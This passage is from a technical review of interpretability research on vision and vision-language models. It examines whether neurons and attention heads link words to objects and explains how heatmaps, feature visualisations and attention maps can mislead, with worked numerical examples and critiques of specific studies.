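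It is also a little surprising that single channels match words. Rotating both sets of channels in the same way leaves every dot product unchanged, so the loss does not favor giving "water" its own channel. The matches may arise because the speech network ends in a ReLU, according to the paper's diagram. Godfrey and colleagues think this step makes single channels special. Rotating both sets of channels and counting the matches again would test this explanation.

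### Detectors for things that nobody named

*Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025) examines CVCL, a model that Vong and colleagues had trained on about 200 hours of SAYCam video from one child, aged 6 to 25 months. Much like CLIP, CVCL learned to give similar vectors to a video frame and to what a parent was saying at that moment. The training data contain 600,285 frames but only 37,500 utterances, so many things in the video are never named. The researchers wanted to know whether CVCL had neurons for them anyway.

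Ke and colleagues named the neurons of the image encoder with CLIP-Dissect, choosing from 30,427 words. One neuron was named "rug", a word that does not occur in the parents' speech. To check such names, they measured each neuron's response to four pictures of single objects on a white background, one of which showed the named object. They counted a trial as correct if that picture activated the neuron most, so chance accuracy was 25%.

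| Image encoder | Words in the parents' speech | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Trained on the same child's video without text | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| Trained on ImageNet categories | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| CLIP | 91.6% | 88.7% |

The encoder in the second row learned from the child's video with DINO, which uses only images, and it did as well as CVCL on both kinds of word. The parents' speech therefore seems to have added little to these neurons, including those for objects that the parents did name. Zhou and colleagues' scene networks also had object channels without ever receiving an object's name, but unlike the DINO encoder, they learned from scene labels.

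This is a match between a channel and an object, but it isn't word-object alignment because CVCL has no representation of the word "rug". The word came from CLIP, which had learned it from captions. A channel that detects an object could still make the object's name easier to learn later, since the model would only have to connect the two. Ke and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in infants, but the experiment doesn't test this. One could add a few utterances containing "rug" to the training data and compare how fast the model learns the word with and without that channel.

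The accuracy figures also need some caution, because the researchers used the same collection of pictures to name the neurons and to test them. The test covers only classes for which they had found a neuron, which for CVCL was slightly less than half of the 200 in the collection. A copy of CVCL with random weights still yielded neurons for about 28% of the classes, so a name from CLIP-Dissect is weak evidence until the neuron passes the picture test. The test averages a neuron's activity over the whole picture, so it doesn't show whether the neuron outlines the rug.

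CVCL's own text encoder chose the right picture only 36.2% of the time for words it had learned. Ke and colleagues present the 79.5% from neurons as an improvement on this, but they picked those neurons with help from CLIP, using pictures from this same collection, while the text encoder had no such help.

Adults estimate that they learned the words for the named concepts found in CVCL at 5.0 years on average, and the words for the unnamed ones at 6.8. The researchers infer that the model's visual understanding is more advanced than its vocabulary. A simpler explanation is that parents mostly use early-learned words with a child under 25 months, so the words missing from their speech are bound to be ones learned later.

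### From attention maps to masks

For larger models, the evidence comes mainly from attention. *Emerging Pixel Grounding in Large Multi-Modal Models Without Grounding Supervision* (Cao, Gui and Wang, 2024) introduced a method called attend-and-segment, which works on an ordinary LLaVA-type model without further training.

1. When the model produces a word such as "cat", record how much attention goes to each image token, in every head of every layer.
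2. Average over all heads and layers to get one map.
3. Subtract the average map over all the words of the answer.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph and pass its highest point to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a separate network that outlines whatever lies at a given point.

The third step is necessary because some background patches attract attention whatever the word is. Suppose an answer consists of just two words.

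| | Background patch | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention for "cat" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Attention for "dog" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "cat" minus average | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Both words point to the background before the subtraction, but "cat" points to the cat afterwards. Kervadec and colleagues summed their maps over heads, and every word seemed to attend to the same boxes. The same subtraction could have revealed a word-object match hidden in those maps.

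To test the method, Cao and colleagues asked models to describe COCO photographs and checked whether the highest point for each object lay inside an annotated mask of the right category. For LLaVA-1.5, 34.0% of these points did, compared with 10.5% of random points. They left out phrases that matched no category present in the photograph, so objects the model made up did not count as errors.

Random points are an easy baseline to beat, because a map that always peaks on the most conspicuous object would also beat them. The subtraction removes much of this problem by cancelling whatever the words have in common. A stricter control would measure how often the point for "dog" lands on the cat.

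On a second benchmark, the model writes a caption, and each phrase in it needs a mask. Recall is the share of annotated objects for which the mask and the phrase are both close enough to the annotation. DiffLMM, the researchers' own version of LLaVA-1.5, adds features from an image generator to those from CLIP.

| Model | Trained with masks | Recall | Average mask IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLaMM | yes | 40.8% | 65.6% |
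| LLaVA-1.5 with attend-and-segment | no | 42.7% | 59.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with attend-and-segment | no | 44.2% | 65.6% |
| DiffLMM with attend-and-segment | no | 44.2% | 62.1% |

These masks depend heavily on SAM, which was trained on a huge number of outlined objects. Cao and colleagues found that attention tends to fall on a few key points within an object. When they gave SAM the whole attention map instead of its highest point, DiffLMM's recall on the validation images fell from 46.6% to 36.5%. LLaVA's attention therefore marks a spot on the object and SAM supplies the shape, so point accuracy is the more relevant measure of word-object alignment.

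They also tried single heads and got worse results. Recall averaged 18.4% over 16 heads and ranged from 4.3% to 34.3%. But these heads came from only four layers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the best heads in the model would do.

### Three heads chosen without masks

Kang and colleagues searched the attention heads in every layer except the first two. They used the last token of a short description, such as "third banana from the right", as the query because the model has processed the whole phrase by then. They reasoned that a good head should direct a lot of attention to the image and concentrate it in one place.

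The first criterion is the sum of a head's attention weights on the image, averaged over 1,000 photograph-description pairs from the RefCOCO dataset. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most heads fell below the required minimum of 0.24.

The second criterion is spatial entropy. Mark every patch whose weight is above the map's average and group adjacent marked patches into clusters. If cluster n contains a share Pₙ of the marked patches, the entropy is

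H = −Σ Pₙ ln Pₙ.

H is 0 when 12 marked patches form a single cluster, 0.69 when they form two clusters of six, and 0.57 when they form clusters of ten, one and one. For each pair, Kang and colleagues listed the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those that passed the first criterion. They counted how often each head appeared on these lists and called the most frequent ones localisation heads.

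Neither criterion uses a mask or a box. A head that always attended to the top left corner would have an entropy of 0 and could be selected, so the procedure does not guarantee that the selected heads follow the text. To check this, the researchers compared the attention maps with RefCOCO's masks. Heads that had appeared on the lists more often tended to have a higher IoU, with rank correlations above 0.7 in all the models. This is stronger evidence than picking the heads with the best IoU would provide, because that search would find some good heads by chance.

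To locate an object, they smoothed the maps of the top three heads, added them up, and drew a box around the largest active area. A box again counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. The table gives accuracy on the validation sets of three collections of descriptions.

| Method | Further trained to locate objects | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads of LLaVA-1.5-13B | no | 87.2% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
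| Shikra-13B | yes | 87.8% | 82.9% | 82.6% |
| GroundVLP, the best earlier method without such training | no | 65.0% | 68.8% | 74.7% |

The method worked in all ten models, though less well in the smallest, where accuracy on RefCOCO was 73.2%. Attention to conspicuous objects alone does not easily explain these scores, since the descriptions often single out one of several similar objects. In the banana example, where LLaVA-1.5-13B failed, its attention head attended to both the third and fourth bananas from the right.

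Both criteria were necessary. Heads chosen only for the highest attention sums scored 23.9% on RefCOCO, and heads chosen only for the lowest entropy scored 31.3%. Choosing new heads for every photograph, instead of keeping the same three, gave 67.4%. Annotations may have influenced the choice to use three heads, but no other step. The comparison supporting that choice used RefCOCO's validation masks, on which LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 70.3% with one head, 74.2% with three and 65.4% with five.

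The larger uncertainty is whether the models were trained on location labels. Kang and colleagues write that the models may have learned about location from box coordinates in their training text. If a model was trained to answer "where is the dog?" with four numbers, location labels have shaped its attention, even though they were given as text. When asked directly for a box on RefCOCOg, LLaVA-1.5-13B was right only 5.3% of the time. This suggests that the model is poor at producing coordinates, but doesn't show that its training text contained none.

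The same doubt applies to attend-and-segment. Cao and colleagues list the sources of LLaVA-1.5's training data, which include Visual Genome and COCO. Both datasets come with object boxes or outlines, but it is unclear from the list whether the training text included any coordinates. So neither source of evidence on LLaVA settles whether the model learned to locate objects without location labels.

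### How the link forms during training

Training a small model from scratch avoids this doubt, because the researchers control the data. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* and followed the models from their first training steps.

The first experiments train a model on transcripts of children's conversations, without images. The transcripts also describe the scene, as in "takes book from mother". Every word has two tokens, one for descriptions and one for speech, so to the untrained model the two tokens for "book" are no more related than "book" and "horse". The model has to learn the link by predicting the next token.

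The test compares two contexts in which the child says "I love this". The scene contains a book in one and a toy in the other, and the researchers record the probability of "book" as the next spoken word in each. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the gain is the surprisal with the wrong scene minus the surprisal with the right one. If "book" has a probability of 0.20 after the book scene and 0.05 after the toy scene, the gain is 3.00 − 1.61 = 1.39. Wu and colleagues averaged the gain over 100 nouns, ten contexts per noun and five training runs.

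Transformers and Mamba-2, a different architecture that also handles long sequences, developed a clear gain. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, developed almost none. The researchers think this is because the LSTM compresses all earlier input into one state and cannot go back to a particular token.

They also argue that the gain reflects more than memorised co-occurrence. Early in training, it was larger for words whose two tokens often occurred near each other, but this relation later weakened while the average gain kept growing. A simpler explanation may be that the model learns common words first and rare ones catch up later. Frequency would then stop predicting the gain, even if the model had learned every link from words occurring together.

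To find the link, the researchers multiplied each attention weight by the loss's sensitivity to that weight. In a 12-layer transformer, this product, called saliency, was highest between the scene token and the position just before the spoken word in layers 7 to 9. Some heads in these layers, which the researchers call aggregate heads, bring information from the scene token to the position where the model predicts the word. A head counts as an aggregate head if at least 30% of its saliency lies on this connection.

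They then set the output of these heads to zero. After 20,000 training steps, this raised surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers left it at 4.76. If the logarithm is natural, the word's probability fell by more than half. As in the GPT-J study, though, the researchers chose which heads to remove by their estimated effect on the same prediction. Heads with equally high saliency from other tokens would have been a better control than random ones.

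The "scene" in this setting is text, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can be read as a study of how a model connects symbols with each other. To get evidence about images, they trained 12-layer transformers on questions and answers about COCO photographs, using image tokens from the image-only encoder DINOv2. They made the mismatched pictures by having an image generator repaint the area inside the object's mask.

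The gain appeared again but was smaller. Here a head counted as an aggregate head if at least 70% of its saliency came from patches inside the object's box. The table shows surprisal at two points in training.

| Training steps | All heads intact | Aggregate heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 9.21 | 9.96 | 9.95 |
| 300,000 | 7.69 | 8.96 | 8.11 |

Early in training, removing the selected heads did no more damage than removing random ones. By the end, it did about three times as much, so the selected heads had taken on a special role during training. However, the box rule is loose, because a head that spreads its saliency evenly passes if the object fills 70% of the picture. With a threshold of 90%, the difference from random heads shrank but remained (8.40 against 7.87).

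These models are also poor at naming what is in a picture. A surprisal of 7.69 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 2,200, again assuming natural logarithms. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the researchers show heads that seem to behave the same way, but they consider systematic tests at that scale an open problem.

### Where labels remained

The table lists where annotations, or models that had learned from them, came into each study.

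| Study | How the image encoder learned | What the language contained | Annotations or other models in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harwath and colleagues | with the speech network; from ImageNet categories in the stronger version | spoken descriptions | masks for scoring, word-object pairs picked by hand |
| Ke and colleagues | from one child's video | parents' speech, or no language at all | CLIP to name the neurons |
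| Cao and colleagues | from captions (CLIP) | captions and answers, possibly with box coordinates | SAM to draw the masks, annotations for scoring |
| Kang and colleagues | from captions in LLaVA's case | possibly box coordinates | descriptions of single objects to choose heads, masks to check them |
| Wu and colleagues | from images alone (DINOv2) | questions and answers | boxes to choose heads, masks to repaint pictures |

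The models never received the labels in the last column, so those labels did not produce the alignment, but they do affect how easily someone could find it. Wu and colleagues use boxes to pick heads that draw on the object, so the existence of such heads is partly a product of the search, and only the effect of removing them is a finding about the model. The evidence from Kang and colleagues is stronger on this point because they chose the heads before looking at the masks.

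Pairing images with language can produce some alignment. Harwath and colleagues trained a model from random weights with no labels beyond the pairing, and the image experiment by Wu and colleagues used an encoder that had learned without text or categories. Both effects are modest but enough to reject the general form of Kervadec and colleagues' claim that tasks alone do not produce alignment, although neither model resembles their two-stream design.

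A network can develop object detectors without being trained on the objects' names, but this does not show that it has linked them to words. Large models clearly contain a few attention heads that locate the object a description refers to, but whether these heads would exist without location labels is unknown. One test would be to remove every coordinate from LLaVA's training text, retrain the model and repeat the search for localisation heads.

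## When feature images and heatmaps mislead

Kang and colleagues checked their localisation heads against masks, but many papers show only a few pictures of a head or channel and leave the reader to judge by eye. These pictures can make weak or coarse activity look strong and precise. Even an accurate picture may show activity that has little effect on the model's answer.

### Choices made in drawing

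A figure with only one image, such as Chaplot and colleagues' single video game frame, shows that a channel can match a label but not how often it does. Showing only the images that most strongly activate a channel hides how it responds to other images, as with the CLIP neuron that looked like a detector for Ghana.

The colour scale is harder to notice. To draw a map, software usually converts its values to colours between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). A common formula is

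(value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value),

with the lowest and highest values taken from the same image. Suppose a channel responds to wheels, and we draw it for four patches of the bus photograph and four patches of a blank wall.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, channel value | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bus, brightness | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Wall, channel value | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
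| Wall, brightness | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The two pictures are identical, although the channel barely activates on the wall. If both images used the same scale from 0 to 7, the brightest patch of the wall would have a brightness of 0.006 and look black.

*AnswerMap* (2026), which introduces a way of making heatmaps from a model's answers about strips of an image, rescales its maps like this before combining them. But it uses the highest value from before rescaling to judge whether an object is present, which is sensible because a rescaled map would have a bright peak even if the object were absent.

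Graphs can mislead in the same way. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted the attention per token that each layer of LLaVA-1.5 gives to the text and to the image. Attention per token was higher for the text in every layer, as they point out, but the two curves cross because each has its own vertical scale. The crossing makes it look as if attention shifts from the text to the image at that depth.

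Enlarging a map can make it look more precise than it is. In Gemma 3, for example, each value on the 16 by 16 grid covers a square of the image 56 pixels wide. If one square has the value 1 and its neighbour 0, interpolation draws a smooth slope between their centres. The halfway point falls at an exact pixel, but the edge of the object could be anywhere nearby. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, enlarged 16-by-16 maps to 224 by 224 pixels to compare them with radiologists' outlines. Each enlarged map had 50,176 values computed from 256, so it could not follow the border of a small lesion even if the model had detected it.

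A fair figure would use the same scale for every image, show the original squares, and include randomly chosen images along with the best ones.

### Images made to activate a channel

Heatmaps show where a channel or head is active in an existing image. A feature visualisation is a new image that software generates to strongly activate a chosen channel. The software starts with random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the channel's value, adjusts the pixels to raise that value, and repeats this many times.

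Suppose a channel receives only two pixels, a and b, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and computes 0.9a + 0.1b. If the pixels start at 0.5 and 0.4, the channel's value is 0.49. The derivatives are 0.9 and 0.1, so a step that adds 0.2 times each derivative changes the pixels to 0.68 and 0.42 and raises the value to about 0.65. After enough steps, both pixels are white and the value is 1.

The feature image for a real channel might show feathers or repeated dog faces. Part of its appearance comes from the penalties and other constraints that researchers add to make the images look more natural. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) first showed that a network can be built with visualisations unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. They then asked the more important question of whether visualisations are reliable for ordinary networks.

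They tested this with Inception-V1, an old convolutional network trained to classify photographs. They used the channels of its last layer, each of which stands for one category, so they knew what each channel should detect. They reasoned that if a visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same channels in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

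For each layer, they measured the similarity of two images by the rank correlation of their activations, which compares the order of the channels from least to most active. They then rescaled the result as

(visualisation with same class − different classes) / (same class − different classes),

where "same class" is the similarity between two photographs of one category and "different classes" the similarity between photographs of two categories. If two cats have a similarity of 0.50, a cat and an airplane 0.30, and a cat and the cat visualisation 0.34, the score is 0.04/0.20, or 0.2. A visualisation that resembles cats as much as another cat photograph does would score 1.

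In the first two thirds of the layers, the scores were close to 0, meaning that a photograph of a cat was about as similar to a cat visualisation as to a photograph of an airplane or a pizza. The scores rose in the last third, where the network has nearly computed its answer. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images.

This conclusion is broader than the test supports. In the earliest layers, two cat photographs may be hardly more alike than a cat and an airplane, so the score there can depend on a very small difference. Photographs of cats also share backgrounds such as sofas and lawns, which a visualisation usually lacks. Drawings of cats might score low for the same reason, so it would help to test them, along with cut-out cats on a plain background. The low scores in the middle layers are harder to explain in these ways,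 because those layers are supposed to respond to parts of objects, such as paws, that a good visualisation should contain. Even there, the test shows only that the picture is a poor guide to the steps by which the network gets from a photograph to the last layer's channel, not that the channel has the wrong name.

### What the strongest image leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about how well someone can use such images to predict a channel's output on another image. They treat the channel as a function f that takes an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a number between 0 and 1. They assume that visualisation works perfectly, so the person knows the image on which f is lowest, the image on which it is highest, and the two values, but nothing else about f.

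One easy strategy is to always guess the midpoint between the lowest and highest values, which is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no strategy can guarantee a smaller error if all we know about f is that it is a neural network. For any strategy and any channel, there is another possible channel with the same visualisations for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image. A second theorem gives the same result for the easier question of whether f is closer to its highest or its lowest value on a new image.

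For example, the two-pixel channel has the same visualisations as a channel that computes 0.1a + 0.9b, because both have their lowest value, 0, when both pixels are black and their highest, 1, when both are white. But when only pixel a is white, the first channel has the value 0.9 and the second 0.1. From the visualisations alone, a reader cannot tell whether the value is nearer the top or the bottom of the range, and any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of the channels.

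Knowing more about the function doesn't help much. The result also holds for networks trained on examples and for functions made of flat pieces. Guarantees are possible for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input. If we know that the function changes only slowly as the image changes, we can at least tell whether its value is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that a prediction is right, but predictions can still be good guesses. It concerns the worst error over all possible images, most of which look like television static, so a prediction could fail on those and still be right for nearly every photograph. The theorem also shows that a misleading alternative exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. Experiments are needed to find out how often visualisations mislead in practice.

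As with synthetic images, the 20 photographs that activate a channel most don't determine how it responds to other photographs, unless we know something else about the channel. The "Ghana" neuron is a real example. Sampling images from the whole range of activity, as Goh and colleagues did, provides some of the missing information.

Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful for forming hypotheses about a channel, but they advise against using it to confirm those hypotheses. They recommend always combining it with real images and other methods.

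### Where attention goes when there is little to find

Most heatmaps of vision-language models show attention, and a large attention weight can be hard to interpret. The weights in a head always add up to one, even when none of the tokens are relevant to that head. The weight then often falls on a few tokens, called attention sinks, that have little to do with the question. *AnswerMap* cites earlier work in which much of the attention in vision-language models fell on image tokens of this kind.

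Suppose a head gives one background patch a score of 4, a patch showing a dog 1, and ten other patches 0. After the softmax, the weights are 0.81 for the background patch, 0.04 for the dog and 0.015 for each of the others. In a heatmap scaled to the highest weight, the dog is almost as dark as the other ten patches, although it gets nearly three times as much attention as each of them. If we leave out the background patch, which is the sink, and recompute the weights, the dog gets 0.21 and the others 0.08 each, and the head seems to have detected the dog.

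Which picture is right depends on the question. The first correctly shows where the weight goes. But a patch's contribution is its weight multiplied by another vector, called the value vector, which the ordinary heatmap leaves out. If the sink's value vector has a length of 0.01 and the dog's a length of 1, their contributions have lengths of 0.008 and 0.04, so the dark dog patch contributes five times as much as the bright sink patch.

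One way to deal with sinks is to subtract the average map over all words, as Cao and colleagues do. Liu and colleagues use a filter that checks whether a patch's value is more than ten times the highest value among its eight neighbours and, if so, replaces it with the neighbours' average. In the example, the filter would reduce a sink surrounded by ordinary patches from 0.81 to 0.015. Liu and colleagues attribute such isolated peaks to patches that happen to resemble the relevant ones in texture, rather than to sinks, but their filter would remove sinks too.

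The filter had a practical purpose, because the maps were used to help models answer questions and filtering improved the answers. But the filtered map would be a misleading description of the head if the caption didn't mention that the filter had removed most of the attention.

### Three tests of a heatmap

Researchers judge heatmaps by three standards that are easy to confuse. Suppose someone shows a model an image of a husky pulling a sled through snow and asks, "Which animal is pulling the sled?" Researchers can check whether the heatmap overlaps with the region labeled "husky", whether some property of the map predicts that the answer is correct, and whether changing the region the map marks changes the answer.

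| What happens | Map overlaps with the dog | Answer is correct | Hiding the marked region changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map marks the dog and the model recognises it | yes | yes | yes |
| The map marks the dog, but the model guesses "dog" from the word "sled" | yes | yes | no |
| The map marks the snow, from which the model infers a dog | no | yes | yes |
| The map marks the dog, but the model takes it for a wolf | yes | no | yes |

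In the third row, the map misses the dog but correctly shows what the model relied on. Overlap measures how well the map matches what a person considers relevant, so low overlap can mean either that the map is bad or that the model uses something unexpected. In the last row, the map shows the right place and the relevant evidence, but the answer is wrong.

Testing whether a heatmap property predicts correctness also requires many answers instead of one. The property is a useful warning sign only if its values tend to differ between right and wrong answers, and it can fail this test even if every map shows exactly what the model used.

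### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

In a July 2026 audit, Sadanandan and Behzadan applied tests of overlap and causal effect to models that answer questions about chest X-rays. They examined MedGemma-4B as released, two versions of it with additional training, the general model Qwen3-VL-8B, and the medical model LLaVA-RAD. For comparison, they included two classifiers trained on chest X-rays, whose heatmaps came from Grad-CAM.

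Sadanandan and Behzadan first compared attention with boxes drawn by radiologists on 637 images. They averaged the attention over all heads in layers 10 to 20 and kept the top 10% of patches. For the original MedGemma, the score was 0.037 for the correct box, 0.042 for the same box shifted, and 0.048 and 0.052 for two kinds of random box. These controls show that the maps did no better on the abnormality than elsewhere. But averaging over heads may hide a few that do locate the abnormality, as summing could in Kervadec and colleagues' maps. Sadanandan and Behzadan varied the layers but not the heads, so their result applies to the usual heatmap, not to every attention head.

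The second test used exact outlines on 643 images. No method put more than 22% of the heatmap inside the outline for any of the vision-language models.

For the third test, they covered each of the 256 patches with grey, one at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for its answer fell. This gave a map of causal effects, which they compared with the attention map by rank correlation. The table also shows how much of each map lay inside the radiologist's box.

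| Model | Correlation of attention with effect | Attention inside the box | Effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, five layers trained further | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers trained further | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

In four of the five models, patches with more attention tended to affect the answer slightly less. The correlation was positive for LLaVA-RAD, but that model gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases, so the image hardly affected its answers. On a second dataset, the correlations for MedGemma were slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06, so the sign may depend on the images. In both datasets, attention poorly predicted which patches affected the answer.

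In the last column, over 80% of the effect also lay outside the radiologist's box, so even a perfect map of what these models rely on would have done badly in the overlap tests. This is a reason not to attribute all of the poor overlap to the heatmaps. The high percentage may be partly due to covering one patch at a time. If an enlarged heart fills 40 patches, the other 39 still show it when one is grey, so the measured effect is small.

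Sadanandan and Behzadan's results only partly support their claim that the two classifiers pass all three tests, which would show that good heatmaps can pass. The classifiers' heatmaps matched the outlines significantly better than shuffled ones did. But one classifier, DenseNet121, had 20.9% of its heatmap inside the outline, while the best figure for MedGemma was 21.4%. The DenseNet121 heatmap's highest point fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, compared with 42.9% for attention in a MedGemma with further training. Since these figures are similar, it is hard to see why DenseNet121 passes and MedGemma fails.

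The table for the patch-covering test has no row for either classifier. DenseNet121 passed a related test, which uncovers the image in the order given by the heatmap and measures how quickly the classifier's answer returns. It scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. The 0.024 difference is statistically significant but no larger than the largest difference among the vision-language models. The audit is good evidence that attention in vision-language models is a poor guide to causal effect, but weaker evidence that classifier heatmaps are much better.

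A model's reliance on the right region can vary with the dataset. CheXagent, another model for chest X-rays, doesn't provide attention that can be drawn as a heatmap, so Sadanandan and Behzadan covered the region inside the radiologist's box and compared the effect with that of covering a random region of the same size. The difference was 0.04 on one dataset, which could have been due to chance, and 0.57 on another.

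### Restoring one token at a time

*Where To Look?* (S, Bhatt and Singh, August 2026) uses causal tracing, which changes the model's internal activity rather than changing the image by covering patches. The study starts with CLIP and a description such as "the lady with the blue shirt". The procedure has three runs.

1. Run the model on the original image and record how well image and text match.
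2. Run it on a damaged version of the image, where the match is usually worse.
3. Run it on the damaged image again, but replace one token in one layer with the same token from the first run.

The effect of the token is the share of the loss that this replacement recovers,

Γ = (restored − damaged) / (original − damaged).

If the scores are 0.30 for the original image, 0.10 for the damaged one and 0.16 after the replacement, Γ is 0.06/0.20, or 0.3. S and colleagues then computed the IoU between the token's patch and the box around the described object and correlated it with Γ.

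For CLIP, the correlation was 0.062 over 100 examples. It was similar in five larger models when the researchers damaged the images with noise.

| Model | Images damaged with noise | Images damaged with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.091 | 0.029 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.042 | −0.022 |
| InternVL | 0.040 | 0.012 |

Even a correlation of 0.09 means that overlap accounts for less than 1% of the variation in effect. The correlations are low even though some tokens are important. In Qwen-2.5, the most important token recovered an average of 54% of the loss with noise and 80% with blur.

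The overlap measure, IoU, is a problem, however, because it compares a single patch with the whole box. If a box covers 20 patches, a patch that lies entirely inside it has an IoU of 1/20, or 0.05. S and colleagues take a token with a Γ of 0.718 and an IoU of 0.049 as a sign that important tokens can lie away from the object, but a patch with that IoU could lie completely inside the box. If they pooled patches from different images, the correlation would also be less reliable, because a patch inside a large box counts as a worse match than one inside a small box. The share of each patch that lies inside the box would be a better measure. Other important tokens in the same example had no overlap with the box, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole result.

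A second difficulty is that tokens exchange information in every attention layer. By the middle of the network, a token from the corner of the image may contain information about the lady in the blue shirt, so restoring that token may improve the match even if the corner itself is irrelevant. If the information about her is spread over 30 tokens, restoring any one of them may have little effect. S and colleagues could test this by restoring all the tokens inside the box together and comparing the effect with that of restoring an equal number of tokens outside it.

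Their results do support the warning that an important token's position is a poor indication of which part of the image the model is using, even though a heatmap of such tokens would encourage readers to interpret it that way.

### Focused attention and correct answers

People often trust an answer more when the model's attention is concentrated in one place. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (June 2026), Mann, Xia and colleagues tested whether such answers are more often correct in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. They measured each attention map's entropy, which is low when attention is concentrated, and counted its separate clusters.

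Neither the number of clusters nor the entropy was related to correctness over 3,090 questions, with correlations of 0.001 and −0.012. Both 95% confidence intervals lie between −0.05 and 0.05, so a moderate relation across the whole collection is very unlikely. When the model answered the same question ten times, the share of answers that agreed had a stronger correlation with correctness, 0.429.

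Pooling different kinds of questions may have hidden some relations. A good heatmap for "How many players are there?" should have several clusters, while a good one for "Is there a chair?" should probably have a single cluster. Mann and colleagues also repeated the analysis with only the attention heads that contributed most to the scores the model uses to pick its next word. For PaliGemma, the best result explained 8% of the variation in correctness, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. For the other two models, the correlation was below 0.1.

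Attention maps also contain more information than these two numbers capture. Mann and colleagues trained a small network on LLaVA's complete maps from all 32 layers to predict whether the answer was correct. The network reached an AUC of 0.725, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.784 for agreement between repeated answers. So attention carries some information about correctness, but a person can't see it by checking how focused the map looks.

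Individual cases help explain this. In one, the model attended only to a chair but answered "no" when asked whether there was a chair. Mann and colleagues found concentrated attention on the relevant object in 15% of the wrong answers they examined. In 22% of the correct answers, attention was scattered, often because the question concerned the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. Sinks could weaken the relation further, since a map can be highly concentrated on a patch unrelated to the question.

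### The right place and the wrong answer

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. They used questions for which people had marked the part of the image that contains the answer, such as a line of text on a receipt. In the deeper layers, the marked patches got much more attention than the rest of the image, whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

For each model, about 100 labelled examples were used to pick the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the marked regions. In six models from the LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma families, the processed maps from these layers separated marked from unmarked patches with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.85. This is much better than the overlap on chest X-rays. Selecting the layers this way probably contributed to the better result. The images may have contributed too, because a line of text is easier to recognise than a subtle change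 in a lung.

Attention to a patch doesn't show that the patch's image tokens contain what the model needs. Liu and colleagues describe the wrong answers as cases in which the model sees the evidence but doesn't believe it. They may be right, but if the image encoder doesn't distinguish a 3 from an 8, the language model can also attend to the right digit and still give the wrong total. To separate the two explanations, one could train a simple classifier to read the digit from the patch's image tokens. If the classifier succeeds where the model fails, the tokens contained the information and the model didn't use it.

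They also tested whether the maps can improve answers by darkening the image where attention was low and asking the question again. With their settings, a pixel with a map value of 1 keeps its full brightness and one with a value of 0.1 keeps 55%. The share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points across eight models, and from 73.4% to 78.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The largest gain, 11.1 points, was for a version of LLaVA-NeXT. But Liu and colleagues had technical problems extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT family and InternVL3.5, so they used maps from Qwen2.5-VL for those models. These gains show that one model's attention can help another find the answer, but they don't show where LLaVA-NeXT or InternVL attends. The relevant results, for Qwen and Gemma, suggest that attention often contains correct information about location that the model doesn't fully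 use.

### Hiding what the map marks

If a heatmap shows what a model relies on, hiding the marked regions should lower accuracy more than hiding random ones. Mann and colleagues report that masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. These figures alone are hard to interpret, because masking any 30% of the patches might lower accuracy by a similar amount.

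Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) include that comparison in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*. Their system adds a small module to Qwen3-VL-8B. Whenever the model writes down something it needs to check in the image, the module attends to the image and passes 32 vectors back. On V\* Bench, a test of small visual details, the complete system was right 83.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 36.5% when Zhu and colleagues masked the regions the module attended to most, and to 77.7% when they masked the same number of random regions.

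This is strong evidence that the marked regions matter for the answers. It doesn't contradict the results for ordinary attention, because Zhu and colleagues rewarded the module for matching another model's attention maps, which indicated the relevant parts of the image. Those maps served as a kind of location label during training, although no person had drawn them.

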